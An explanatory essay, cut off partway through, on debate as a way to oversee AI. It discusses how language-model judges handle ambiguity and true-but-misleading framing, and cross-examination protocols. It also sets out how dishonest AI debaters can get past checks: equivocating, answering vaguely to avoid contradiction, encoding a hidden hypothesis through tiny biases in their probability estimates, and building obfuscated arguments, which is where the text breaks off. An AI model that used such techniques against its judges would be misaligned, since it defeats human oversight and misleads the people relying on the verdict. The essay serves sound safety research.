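Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models a thousand questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who was the president?" has no answer until somebody specifies the year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60–80%. But they did worse on the clear questions, many of which they called ambiguous. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake, judging roughly 90% of the clear questions correctly but only 15–27% of the ambiguous ones.

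When simply asked to answer the questions, the models hardly ever mentioned ambiguity. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. They asked even less often when given relevant passages from Wikipedia. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. This could matter for debate, where the judge reads a lot of material that seems to answer the question, but nobody has tested whether debate transcripts have the same effect.

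The models also differed from people in the kinds of ambiguity they identified. They too often attributed ambiguity to two people or things sharing a name, and rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent or a single battlefield. Whether "the iceberg" includes the air inside it looks more like a problem of scope than of shared names.

These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on false definitions of technical terms. In one part of the study, most models rejected between 89.6% and 96.2% of the false definitions. Opus 4.6 with reasoning rejected only 63.0%, partly because it noticed flaws but accepted the definitions anyway. All the models were better at spotting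 wrong terms than crucial omissions. Judging a definition is easier than tracking a word's meaning through a debate, but the Opus 4.6 result suggests that a judge can notice a problem and still not act on it.

Equivocation can also lead models to abandon answers they know. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested models on factual questions they had answered correctly, excluding cases in which a false claim without an argument changed the model's answer. They gave the model up to three arguments for the wrong answer, each using a particular fallacy. Llama-3.1-405B kept its correct answer in only 29.4% of cases against equivocation, compared with 57.0% against straw man arguments, which misrepresent the opposing view.

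Some models resisted equivocation far more often than others. On one of the four sets of questions, DeepSeek-V3 did so 92.2% of the time, GPT-4 65.3% and Llama-3.1-405B 19.3%. Larger Llama models resisted fallacies better on average, but on this set the 70-billion-parameter version resisted equivocation less often (7.8%) than the 8-billion-parameter version (14.9%).

These figures probably don't measure the effect of ambiguity alone. The researchers had another model invent supporting "facts" for the arguments, so some models may have given in to the false facts rather than the shift in meaning. The test also had no opponent to point out the flaw, which makes it more like consultancy than debate.

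Models can have trouble recognising equivocation even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), the small model GPT-4.1-mini identified none of the equivocations when asked to match faulty arguments to patterns typical of each fallacy. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, and those trained to reason at length often made the opposite mistake, overanalysing sentences and finding fallacies where there were none. These models were still generally good at naming the type of fallacy.

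A debate may bring out more of a model's ability than ordinary question answering does, because the honest debater can point the judge to the ambiguous word. The models Su and Cardie tested did much better when asked about ambiguity directly. But the dishonest debater can also claim that a clear statement is ambiguous, and a judge that sees ambiguity too readily may believe it. A model judge therefore has to recognise clear statements as well as ambiguous ones, and most of the models tested were worse at recognising the clear ones.

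## Can cross-examination hold a debater to one meaning?

In the primes example, the dishonest debater waits to see which step is under attack before deciding what "between" means. Barnes and colleagues tried to remove this advantage with a rule they called cross-examination. Right after each statement, the software running the debate saves a copy of the debater who made it. The opponent can later ask that copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate, what the statement meant.

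Barnes told Filan that under this rule, a statement means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it. The idea of questioning a copy came from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory.

Instead of making an argument, a debater can cross-examine by picking any earlier claim, objection or answer and writing a question. The saved copy then answers, and the question and answer can each be up to 200 characters. The questioner can put the same question to perhaps ten copies, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

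Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes. A debater can ask what a word means, then ask about a word in the answer, and quote only the exchange that exposes the problem.

In the primes example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy answers "greater than 5 and at most 10", so the honest debater attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

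The dishonest debater could give inconsistent answers, but the honest debater can then quote the contradiction. If each copy of the dishonest debater picks one of two meanings at random, the chance that ten copies all pick the same one is only about 0.2%. Even if each copy gives the same meaning 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten gives the other is 65%. The honest debater also knows which meaning is more common and can attack the step that is false under that meaning.

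Cross-examination also lets debaters establish early which claims they both accept, and makes it harder for them to avoid taking a position. Barnes and colleagues thought it seemed to help in several of their physics debates, but they did not report how often judges picked the right answer with and without it.

### The iceberg's displacement

The team's main practical example is an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over.

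"The iceberg's displacement" has many readings, though it sounds precise. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The displacement can be the volume of ice below the waterline, or the volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, which is larger because some of that space contains air. Even "weight" can mean either the iceberg's mass multiplied by gravity or the force pressing down on the water, which is very slightly less because the surrounding air helps hold the iceberg up. The phrase could also refer to displaced air rather than water.

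Suppose the iceberg has 100 litres of ice, weighing 90 kilograms, around a 20-litre bubble entirely below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so 90 litres of the iceberg, including the bubble, are under water. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water.

| Below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
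|---|---|---|
| Ice | 70 litres | 90 litres |
| Air | 20 litres | 0 litres |
| Ice and air together | 90 litres | 90 litres |

If "displacement" refers to the ice alone, it does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill, because the extra ice only replaces air. If it also includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater uses the first meaning to defend the claim that displacement increases, and the second to defend the claim that an increase makes the water spill.

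The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether the displacement means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. There are three cases:

1. **Only ice.** The honest debater quotes this answer and attacks the step from displacement to spilling. Water spills only if the total displacement increases, and the opponent has just said that the claim was only about the ice.
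2. **Ice and air.** The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more. The air doesn't sink with the ice, because it has escaped.
3. **Neither, or no answer.** The honest debater rephrases the question to deal with whatever the copy objected to. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater quotes it to show that the opponent is being evasive.

Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win reliably in the first two cases, but only hoped for this in the third. Winning the third case depends on the judge treating evasion as a sign of dishonesty, which is easier because the judge knows from the rules that one debater is trying to be as helpful as possible.

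The honest debater can quote the definition next to the claim it undermines, so the judge no longer has to notice that a word changed meaning between rounds. The judge still has to understand the difference between ice and ice with air in it.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. A "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP may need a proof of exponential length, which a computer could check in exponential time. For example, a map might have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ countries, far too many to list, but a short program can report whether any two share a border. The problem is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the map so that no two neighbours match.

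Suppose Alice claims that such a colouring exists, and Bob disagrees. The judge could never read the whole colouring, but Bob can ask each copy of Alice for the colour of one country. The copies don't know what Bob has asked the others, so they can't adjust their answers to match. If they always give the same colour for the same country, Alice has in effect committed to a complete colouring. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give two neighbours the same colour, and Bob can show the judge those two answers. If the copies give different colours for the same country, he can show the judge that contradiction. If Alice is telling the truth, all her copies can use the same valid colouring, and Bob will find nothing wrong.

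Barnes and colleagues use the same idea for computations whose states are too large to describe. Without it, the dishonest debater could defend each half of the computation with a different halfway state. The honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for any bit of any state. Their most common answers fix every state in the computation, so the honest debater can tell which half contains an error. The debate keeps halving the computation until one step is left, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

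If the dishonest debater stands by those bits, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If it changes one, the honest debater asks several copies from the start of the debate for that bit. More than half of all copies would give the original value, so at least one of those asked will very probably contradict the new value.

The argument relies on each debater being able to predict the other's answers. Bob can't question Alice's copies about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ countries, so he has to know in advance which two neighbouring countries they will give the same colour. Barnes and colleagues justify this by making the debaters copies of each other and assuming that each knows everything the other knows. If one debater is going to answer at random, the other knows the probability of each answer.

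Even if the debaters are copies of the same model, they will soon know different things as they prepare opposite cases. Barnes told Filan that the debaters would also share activations, the values that a neural network computes as it processes text. One debater might then be able to use the other's intermediate work. Running the same model twice with different instructions doesn't give either debater access to the other's activations.

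Barnes also said in the interview that she had become more worried about the assumption of unlimited computing power, because real models clearly can't solve arbitrary problems in NEXP. If Bob knows that the colouring must contain a mistake but can't find it, his right to ask questions doesn't help him.

### Substitutes for copying a person

The team was testing its rules on people, who can't be copied. One substitute for copying was backtracking. If a debater asks about an earlier statement and gets an unexpected answer, the debate returns to the round in which the opponent made that statement. The opponent confirms the answer, and the debaters replay the debate from there.

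Suppose the honest debater expects "the iceberg" to include the air, so it attacks the claim that displacement increases. The opponent then says that it meant only the ice. After backtracking, the honest debater knows this and can attack the step from displacement to spilling instead. Once a debate finishes without backtracking, both sides have been able to predict every answer they wanted to use, which has the same effect as committing to the answers in advance.

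Allowing debaters to backtrack requires good faith, since a losing debater could do it forever. The debaters also have to explain their thinking to each other well enough that surprises are rare. Barnes and colleagues accepted these requirements because they were using people to test a mechanism meant for machines. If real copies would give AI debaters the right incentives, the human debaters only had to imitate the resulting behavior.

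The other substitute, which the researchers had not tested, used teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters can write notes about what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed what he meant by an earlier statement, she can challenge him with a question. Bob answers it, and so does his partner, who has read the debate and notes only up to that statement. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is correct, Alice's team wins. The idea is that if Bob has changed his meaning to suit the argument, his answer will look suspiciously convenient.

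Commenters on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues soon found problems with this. Alice's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the two answers are equally good, so any team that expects to win less than half the time should challenge. A challenge also lets Alice's partner read the whole debate, which gives the team an advantage even if Bob has done nothing wrong.

### Abstruse questions and vague answers

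One reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question and making Bob's team lose if Bob and his partner disagree. Nobody would have to guess, but the same reader pointed out that Alice could then ask something so abstruse that two honest people would probably answer differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The question needn't have anything to do with the debate.

AI debaters could face the same problem, because the rules let the questioner choose which answer to quote. If an honest model words its answer badly 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers is badly worded is about 40%. Under the team's rules for AI debaters, a contradiction doesn't automatically lose the debate, so the honest debater can still argue that the question was irrelevant or the answer was a slip. But the judge has to decide whether to believe that explanation, and a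 dishonest debater caught in a real contradiction will give the same one.

It can also be hard to tell whether two answers are different. Another reader noted that "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer when the difference between them doesn't matter, but comparing the words would treat them as different. That was why Alice's partner did the guessing, since somebody who understands the debate can ignore differences in style. A judge who doesn't know the subject may find this difficult. "The volume of ice under water" and "the water displaced by the weight of the ice" might sound the same to a layperson, but in the example above they are 70 litres and 90 litres before the air escapes.

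Yes-or-no questions avoid differences in wording between answers, but a debater could avoid contradicting itself by having every copy always say "yes". The readers discussed asking one copy whether a claim is true and another whether it is false, so that answering "yes" to both would be a contradiction. The person who proposed yes-or-no questions also pointed out that the questioner could word the question so that "yes" helps its own case.

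Barnes and colleagues worried most about a debater whose answers are too vague to contradict each other or to reveal which step is wrong. They argued that this debater would still need specific claims to support its case. If a copy of the debater is asked whether claim C is true and replies that the question is badly framed, the honest debater can quote that reply when the debater later relies on C. But some questions really are badly framed, such as whether the King of France is bald, so the judge can't punish every refusal to say yes or no. The team thought that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat cross-examination.

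Vagueness can also hide that the debater hasn't chosen a meaning. One reader compared this to a guessing game in which a player changes the secret word whenever the other gets close, but always to a word that fits all the clues so far. Asking a copy of the player for the word itself exposes this faster than asking for more clues, because the copy has to choose a word without knowing which ones will become inconvenient. In a debate, asking "What exactly do you mean by the iceberg's displacement?" may therefore reveal more than a series of narrow questions.

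Barnes and colleagues also had doubts about training. A dishonest debater does best when all its copies give the same meaning and the opponent can't predict which one. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose if they make different moves but have no way to agree on a move in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team can always play paper. If teammates choose at random, they make the same move only a third of the time. Neither approach is stable, and the researchers suspected that cross-examination has no equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own.

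Training could therefore lead to strange behaviour, or debaters might keep changing strategies without improving. This matters less if honesty wins whatever the opponent does, because the honest debater then has no reason to change strategy, even if the dishonest one keeps doing so. But Barnes and colleagues had no proof that honesty wins against every strategy in ordinary-language debates.

Even perfect cross-examination would only catch inconsistency. A model with a consistent bias would pass, because all its copies would share the bias.

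### Putting a probability on each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, use copies for a different purpose. They start with the example of a language model that drafts laws or contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having experts read every draft would be too expensive. They wanted the amount of human judgment to stay the same however long the task gets, and the honest debater to need little more computing power than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly efficient because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

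Judging a debate is simple if people always agree about each step. Alice writes out all her work, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. But people often disagree, so the researchers treat a judgment as the answer of a person chosen at random.

In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her instructions include leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. For each study, the protocol works as follows:

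1. Alice estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would say the study has a clear flaw. Suppose she says 75%.
2. Alice asks a copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a copy of Alice for another. The protocol adds them and drops any whole number, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's estimate, the study counts as flawed. Here 0.3 is below 0.75, so Alice leaves the study out.
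4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it to dispute the estimate. If he stops it, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it. The copies keep the random numbers fair, but they aren't asked what a word means. They can't see each other's numbers, so the total is random as long as at least one of them is honest.

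Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whatever the opponent does. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes an honest win more likely. The proof requires that small errors in individual judgments have little effect on the final answer. The average answer in a survey meets this requirement, for example. Whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because a single error can reverse it.

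The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the task, but it can be very large. With the constants in the paper's proof, a dispute about one step takes about 20 million judgments if errors in judgments carry over in full to the final answer. The researchers chose these constants to make the proof work, so a practical version might need far fewer judgments, but the result doesn't show that the number would be manageable.

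The protocol handles some ambiguity well. If half the raters count a small sample as a "clear methodological flaw" and half do not, Alice can report 50% for a study whose only problem is a small sample. But the protocol doesn't stop a phrase from changing meaning between steps. In the iceberg argument, most raters might accept that the displacement increases, because they are thinking of the ice. Most might also accept that an increase in displacement makes water spill, because they are thinking of the ice and air together. Alice's estimates for both steps could then be accurate even though her conclusion is false.

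To catch this, either Alice would have to define her terms in the text that raters see, or the instructions would have to include a check for consistent meanings. The guarantee also applies only to reasoning that people could judge correctly if they had time to go through it all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgments are wrong, and suggest fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true, as another way to model unclear judgments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later proposed a protocol for arguments whose flaw is too hard to find.

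Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure in which one debater, Alice, writes out a whole computation and the other, Bob, points to a mistake. They measure how many bits of the debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with about a million logic gates, 23 bits are enough, with 20 to find the gate Bob points to and 3 to check its two inputs and its output. They prove that this number grows only with the logarithm of the input length for any problem debate can efficiently decide. Nobody questions a saved copy in this version, and it doesn't protect against ambiguity because it assumes that everything Alice writes down is a 0 or a 1.

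### What language models have yet to show

A language model is much easier to cross-examine than a person. The experimenter can remove messages from the text that the model receives and then ask the question. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, nobody has to store a separate copy of the model.

Even so, no published experiment appears to have tested whether cross-examination stops language-model debaters from equivocating. A useful test would give dishonest debaters arguments that depend on a change of meaning, like the one about the iceberg, and compare how often judges pick the right answer with and without cross-examination. It would also include honest arguments with equally ambiguous words, to check whether the questions make honest debaters look evasive. For now, the evidence that cross-examination works in practice comes mainly from a few debates between people, who used substitutes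 for the copies.

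## Can a debater mislead with statements that are all true?

Cross-examination can catch a debater who changes what a statement means, but not one who misleads the judge with true statements whose meaning stays the same. Framing means choosing, ordering or wording true statements so that the judge draws a particular conclusion. Suppose the question is "Should we interview Eve?" and the debater arguing against it knows that Eve met 48 of her 50 deadlines last year. "Eve missed two deadlines" is true but leaves out the 48 she met. "Eve quarrelled with her manager and left a month later" is also true, but the order suggests that she left because of the quarrel, when she had already accepted a better job. "Eve was on time on Friday" suggests that she was late the rest of the week.

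The remark about Friday relies on implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys without stating it. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) explains that Grice thought people interpret remarks in conversation by assuming that speaker and listener have common interests. A helpful colleague would mention Friday only if something about it was unusual.

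The two economists argue that this assumption doesn't hold when one person is trying to persuade the other. In their example, an election has ten voters, and someone who knows all their views tells you that three support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, you would assume that the three are typical and that A will probably win. But if the speaker wants you to think A will win whether or not it's true, the statement is weak evidence, because the speaker could truthfully say the same thing even if the other seven voters opposed A.

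### Weighing a speaker's choice of argument

Glazer and Rubinstein work out how a listener should allow for a speaker's choice of which true facts to present. In their model, five independent facts bear on a question, and each is equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener should agree with the speaker if at least three facts favour the speaker. The speaker knows all five facts and can't lie, but has time to present only two.

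The five facts have 32 equally likely combinations. A listener who accepts any two favourable facts is wrong in the ten combinations where exactly two facts favour the speaker. The listener does better by accepting only certain pairs, such as neighbouring facts. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) had already given the best rule for a single speaker, which splits the facts into two groups, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, and requires both facts to come from the same group.

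| The listener accepts | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects | Errors out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any two facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| two neighbouring facts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| two facts from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A speaker with at least three favourable facts always has two from the same group, so the last rule never rejects a good case. All five facts carry the same weight, so facts 1 and 4, taken literally, are as good as facts 1 and 2. But a speaker who shows 1 and 4 evidently had no favourable pair from the same group, and therefore has no third favourable fact.

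Sometimes the listener can demand stronger evidence. Suppose a job applicant has taken two unrelated tests and wants to show that, on average, they beat at least half the population, but can present only one result. A listener who accepts any result better than half the population's is wrong a quarter of the time. Requiring a result better than two-thirds of the population's reduces the error rate to a sixth, although it turns away some applicants who did moderately well on both tests. These calculations assume the speaker knows the rule, so a judge could announce it in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener can't do better by leaving some decisions to chance.

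Adding an opponent helps only if the opponent can reply. Suppose Alice and Bob each present one of the five facts. If they choose at the same time, the best rule makes the equivalent of five errors, one more than with a single speaker. If Bob chooses after hearing Alice, the best rule makes only three:

| Alice shows fact | Bob wins only if he replies with fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
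| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose Alice shows fact 1 and Bob replies with fact 3. Bob would have won by showing fact 2 instead, so the listener can infer from his not showing it that fact 2 favours Alice. Alice therefore wins by two facts to one, even though each debater showed only one. She would also have won if she had shown fact 3 and Bob had replied with fact 1, because Bob needed fact 4. Alice wins with whichever of the two facts she shows first, although neither is better evidence than the other.

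People may intuitively answer an opponent's example with a similar one. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. Their opponent had just shown that it got worse in Bangkok, and they had time to cite an improvement in only one other city. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by at most 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels. In a similar question about television schedules, 69% of 58 students answered evidence about Tuesday with evidence about Wednesday rather than Thursday.

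The distance between the cities is irrelevant to whether education improved in most capitals. But if listeners expect a nearby example, they may take a distant one as a sign that the debater had nothing better. This could hurt an honest debater whose best evidence comes from Cairo. The surveys were small, though, and asked students how they would argue, not how they would judge.

The listener in these models also has a large advantage over the judge of an AI debate, because the listener knows that there are exactly five facts, that they matter equally, and what each debater could have shown. A judge who doesn't understand the subject can't tell what is missing.

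### True claims in a misleading framework

The opponent can often tell, and may only need to add what the other side left out, such as the 48 deadlines Eve met. A debater who has broken the problem down in the wrong way is harder to answer, and dishonest debaters often did this in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran.

A well-known riddle shows how this works. Three hotel guests pay £10 each for a room. The receptionist realises that the room costs only £25 and gives a porter £5 to take back to them. The porter gives each guest £1 and keeps £2. A debater now argues that a pound has disappeared:

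1. Each guest has paid £9, which makes £27.
2. The porter has £2.
3. £27 and £2 make £29, but the guests originally handed over £30.

All three claims are true. The mistake is to add the porter's £2 to the £27, which already includes it. The hotel has £25 of the £27 and the porter has the other £2. An honest debater who disputes any of the three claims will lose, and one who looks for the missing pound has accepted the misleading framing.

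This is why it matters that both sides in structured debate make their own case. The honest debater can explain where the £27 went instead of only attacking the other side's sum. But the judge must then decide which of two frameworks is right when the claims in both are true, and recursion was supposed to avoid that kind of overall comparison.

### Asking which answer is better

Recursion alone doesn't help with the riddle, because the next round has to be about one of the claims in the current round, and all of them are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a meta-question to every round: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The honest debater can make this the topic of the next round and explain why the other side's claims are misleading.

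The meta-question works well for the riddle. In the new round, the honest debater claims that the porter's £2 came out of the guests' £27. The dishonest debater must either accept this and lose, or deny it and defend a false statement that the judge can check.

Claims can also mislead when each is plausible but they can't all be true. Suppose the dishonest debater needs both A and B to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but not which, and gives each a 50% chance. A judge who treats the claims as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true, but the actual chance is zero. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, both debaters answer each question as if the debater who asked it had answered their own earlier questions correctly. The honest debater can then give A a 50% chance, and B a 0% chance if A is true.

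The meta-question helps less when the answer depends on weighing many considerations. Suppose one side points out that Eve missed two deadlines and quarrelled with her manager, the other points out that she met 48 deadlines and earned a promotion, and neither disputes the other's facts. Asking which answer is better given these facts is almost the same as asking whether to interview Eve. The debaters can spend another round discussing, say, how serious the missed deadlines were, but that round also has a meta-question, and they may keep choosing the meta-question until the debate ends.

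The judge then still has to rely on an overall impression, though perhaps of a smaller part of the dispute. The meta-question avoids this only if the misleading step depends on something the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano list the meta-question as a solution but give no figures for how often it helped judges find the right answer.

### Readers without an opponent

Language models can be easy to mislead with true statements when nobody argues the other side. In *Lying with Truths*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on simulated social media feeds about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. They tried to make the models accept false rumours as true, using only posts based on tweets that annotators had marked as true or as non-rumours. Another language model checked that the posts remained factual.

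The eight proprietary models adopted the false conclusion 74.4% of the time on average, and the six open-weight models 70.6%. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The order of the posts made some difference; for one event, the rate fell from 77.0% to 69.7% when the researchers didn't deliberately arrange them.

Reasoning sometimes made models easier to mislead. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason adopted the false conclusion 79.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary model of the same size. Asking two models to reason step by step raised their rates by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points. Hu and colleagues think that models good at connecting facts also find connections that aren't there. But greater ability didn't always make a model easier to mislead. The full version of GPT-4.1 was misled 65.9% of the time, compared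 with 85.5% for the smallest version.

The researchers also had a model judge the reports that the misled models wrote. Although the judge could also read the original posts, it accepted the false conclusion more than half the time. No opponent tried to expose the rumour, however, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation left out the competing accounts that real events attract. Their results show that checking each statement for truth is not enough, but not how well an honest debater could counter the false impression.

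### A correct verdict with a hidden purpose

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who wins with the right answer but chooses arguments that also serve another purpose. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and many true arguments would show that it is. A debater who also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage can choose evidence that points that way, and the judge still correctly concludes that the bridge is unsafe.

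The researchers separate the debater's task objective, Φ, which is to win the debate, from a hidden or "latent" objective, Ψ. The debater tries to maximise Φ + λΨ, where λ is the importance of the hidden objective, but uses only strategies that keep the expected value of Φ above an acceptable level. Rewarding correct verdicts doesn't stop the debater from pursuing the hidden objective if many different arguments would win.

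The hidden objective they study is to reveal information about a hypothesis Q that is not part of the question. They call this hidden-hypothesis disclosure and define it as mutual information:

Ψ = I(Q; V | X) = H(Q | X) − H(Q | V, X)

X is the question, V is everything the judge sees of the debate, and H is uncertainty in bits. If Q is a yes-or-no hypothesis with even odds, its uncertainty is one bit, so disclosure is one bit if the debate settles Q and zero if it reveals nothing about Q.

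A simplified example from the paper shows how a correct answer can disclose something. A program has to find any correct entry in a list. The list has 16 correct entries, 12 in one half and 4 in the other, and Q is which half has 12. The program tries entries at random and returns the first correct one. Its answer is always right, but has a 75% chance of coming from the half with 12. Anyone who sees the answer can therefore guess Q with 75% accuracy. This reduces their uncertainty about Q from 1 bit to about 0.81, so the answer discloses about 0.19 bits.

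### How much bias goes unnoticed?

The main results concern the protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in which Alice estimates a probability at each step and Bob can dispute it. In Holland and colleagues' strategy, Alice makes an honest estimate, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is true or subtracts it if Q is false. This makes her estimates slightly wrong, so she relies on the protocol's tolerance for error.

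If the bias Δ in Alice's reported probabilities is below 1/(16d), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the original computation gives "yes". Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly errors in individual steps affect the final answer. With K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, so Alice would report a probability of 75% as 75.04% or 74.96%. Bob disputes her estimate only if it differs from his own by at least a third of a percentage point. A larger bias can disclose more, but Bob is more likely to catch it.

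Holland and colleagues prove that disclosure grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the bias and T is the number of rounds, up to a maximum set by the initial uncertainty about Q. If Bob never disputes an estimate, the judge sees only a series of yes-or-no results. Detecting the bias is then like detecting that a coin is very slightly unfair, which takes very many tosses. With K = 1 and Δ at its limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. The theorem leaves out constant factors, but a debate of ten rounds would disclose almost nothing this way.

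A dispute can reveal far more, because the judge then sees the exact estimate. Suppose Alice bases her estimate on ten samples, so an honest estimate is always a multiple of 10%, and Δ is one percentage point. If her samples give 70%, she can report 71% to signal that Q is true or 69% to signal that it is false. A judge who doesn't know this code will notice nothing, but the estimate still fully reveals whether Q is true.

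Disclosure therefore measures what somebody could work out from the transcript, not what the judge believes after reading it. It doesn't measure deception either. If neglected maintenance did damage the bridge, disclosing this may help the judge. And a debater who hints at neglected maintenance in every debate, whatever the facts, discloses nothing by this measure, because the hints don't depend on Q. Holland and colleagues mention that a hidden objective could instead be to bring the judge's beliefs close to the ones the debater wants, but they don't analyse this. Their results are entirely theoretical, with no tests on readers, and their model represents framing only as small changes in probabilities, leaving out wording and emphasis.

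### Checking for a persistent bias

To limit this kind of disclosure, Holland and colleagues also let Bob claim that Alice's estimates have been biased in one direction over the last W rounds, even if no single estimate was far enough off to dispute. The judge then makes a new estimate for every step in this window and averages the differences from Alice's. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves any constant bias.

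The check catches a bias of at least 1/(d√W), where W is the number of rounds in the window. Alice wins at most one debate in 150 with such a bias, but at least 60% of debates without it when her claim is correct. To catch biases as small as 1/(16d), the window must cover 256 rounds. If every step in that window depends on human judgment, the judge would need about 11 billion human judgments, given the constants in the proof and K = 1. A dispute about a single step would need 20 million.

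Alice could also avoid the check by switching the direction of her bias. If Q is true, she could overestimate in odd rounds and underestimate in even ones, and do the opposite if Q is false. Her errors would average about zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could still work out Q. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied, not that it keeps the rest of the transcript from revealing information.

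## Do the formal guarantees survive long arguments and judges who misread?

Even if every word in a debate has one meaning and nobody misleads the judge by omission, debate can still fail in two ways. An argument may be so long that neither debater can find the mistake in it, or the judge may misread the claim on which the debate ends. Theorists have designed a protocol for long arguments, but for misreading they mostly rely on assumptions about how good the judges are.

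### Mistakes that neither debater can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that their improved rules had not solved. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which both debaters knew was wrong because they knew the right answer, but in which neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but a fast test can show that a number has factors without finding any. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has factors, and presents the result of such a test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks some number X, and argues:

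1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If it could always tell, it could find the factors by asking about smaller and smaller ranges. It can only reply that, since the test shows that factors exist, one of the claims must be wrong. But the dishonest debater can reply to the honest proof in the same way, by insisting that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

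In both cases, therefore, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says that each step is very probably right, and another who says that there is a mistake but can't point to it. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. To tell the two arguments apart, the judge has to check so many steps that the debate no longer saves any work.

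Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so failing to find an error is better evidence. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they saw no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The method was roughly as follows:

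1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend both of these claims in the same way, and keep going.

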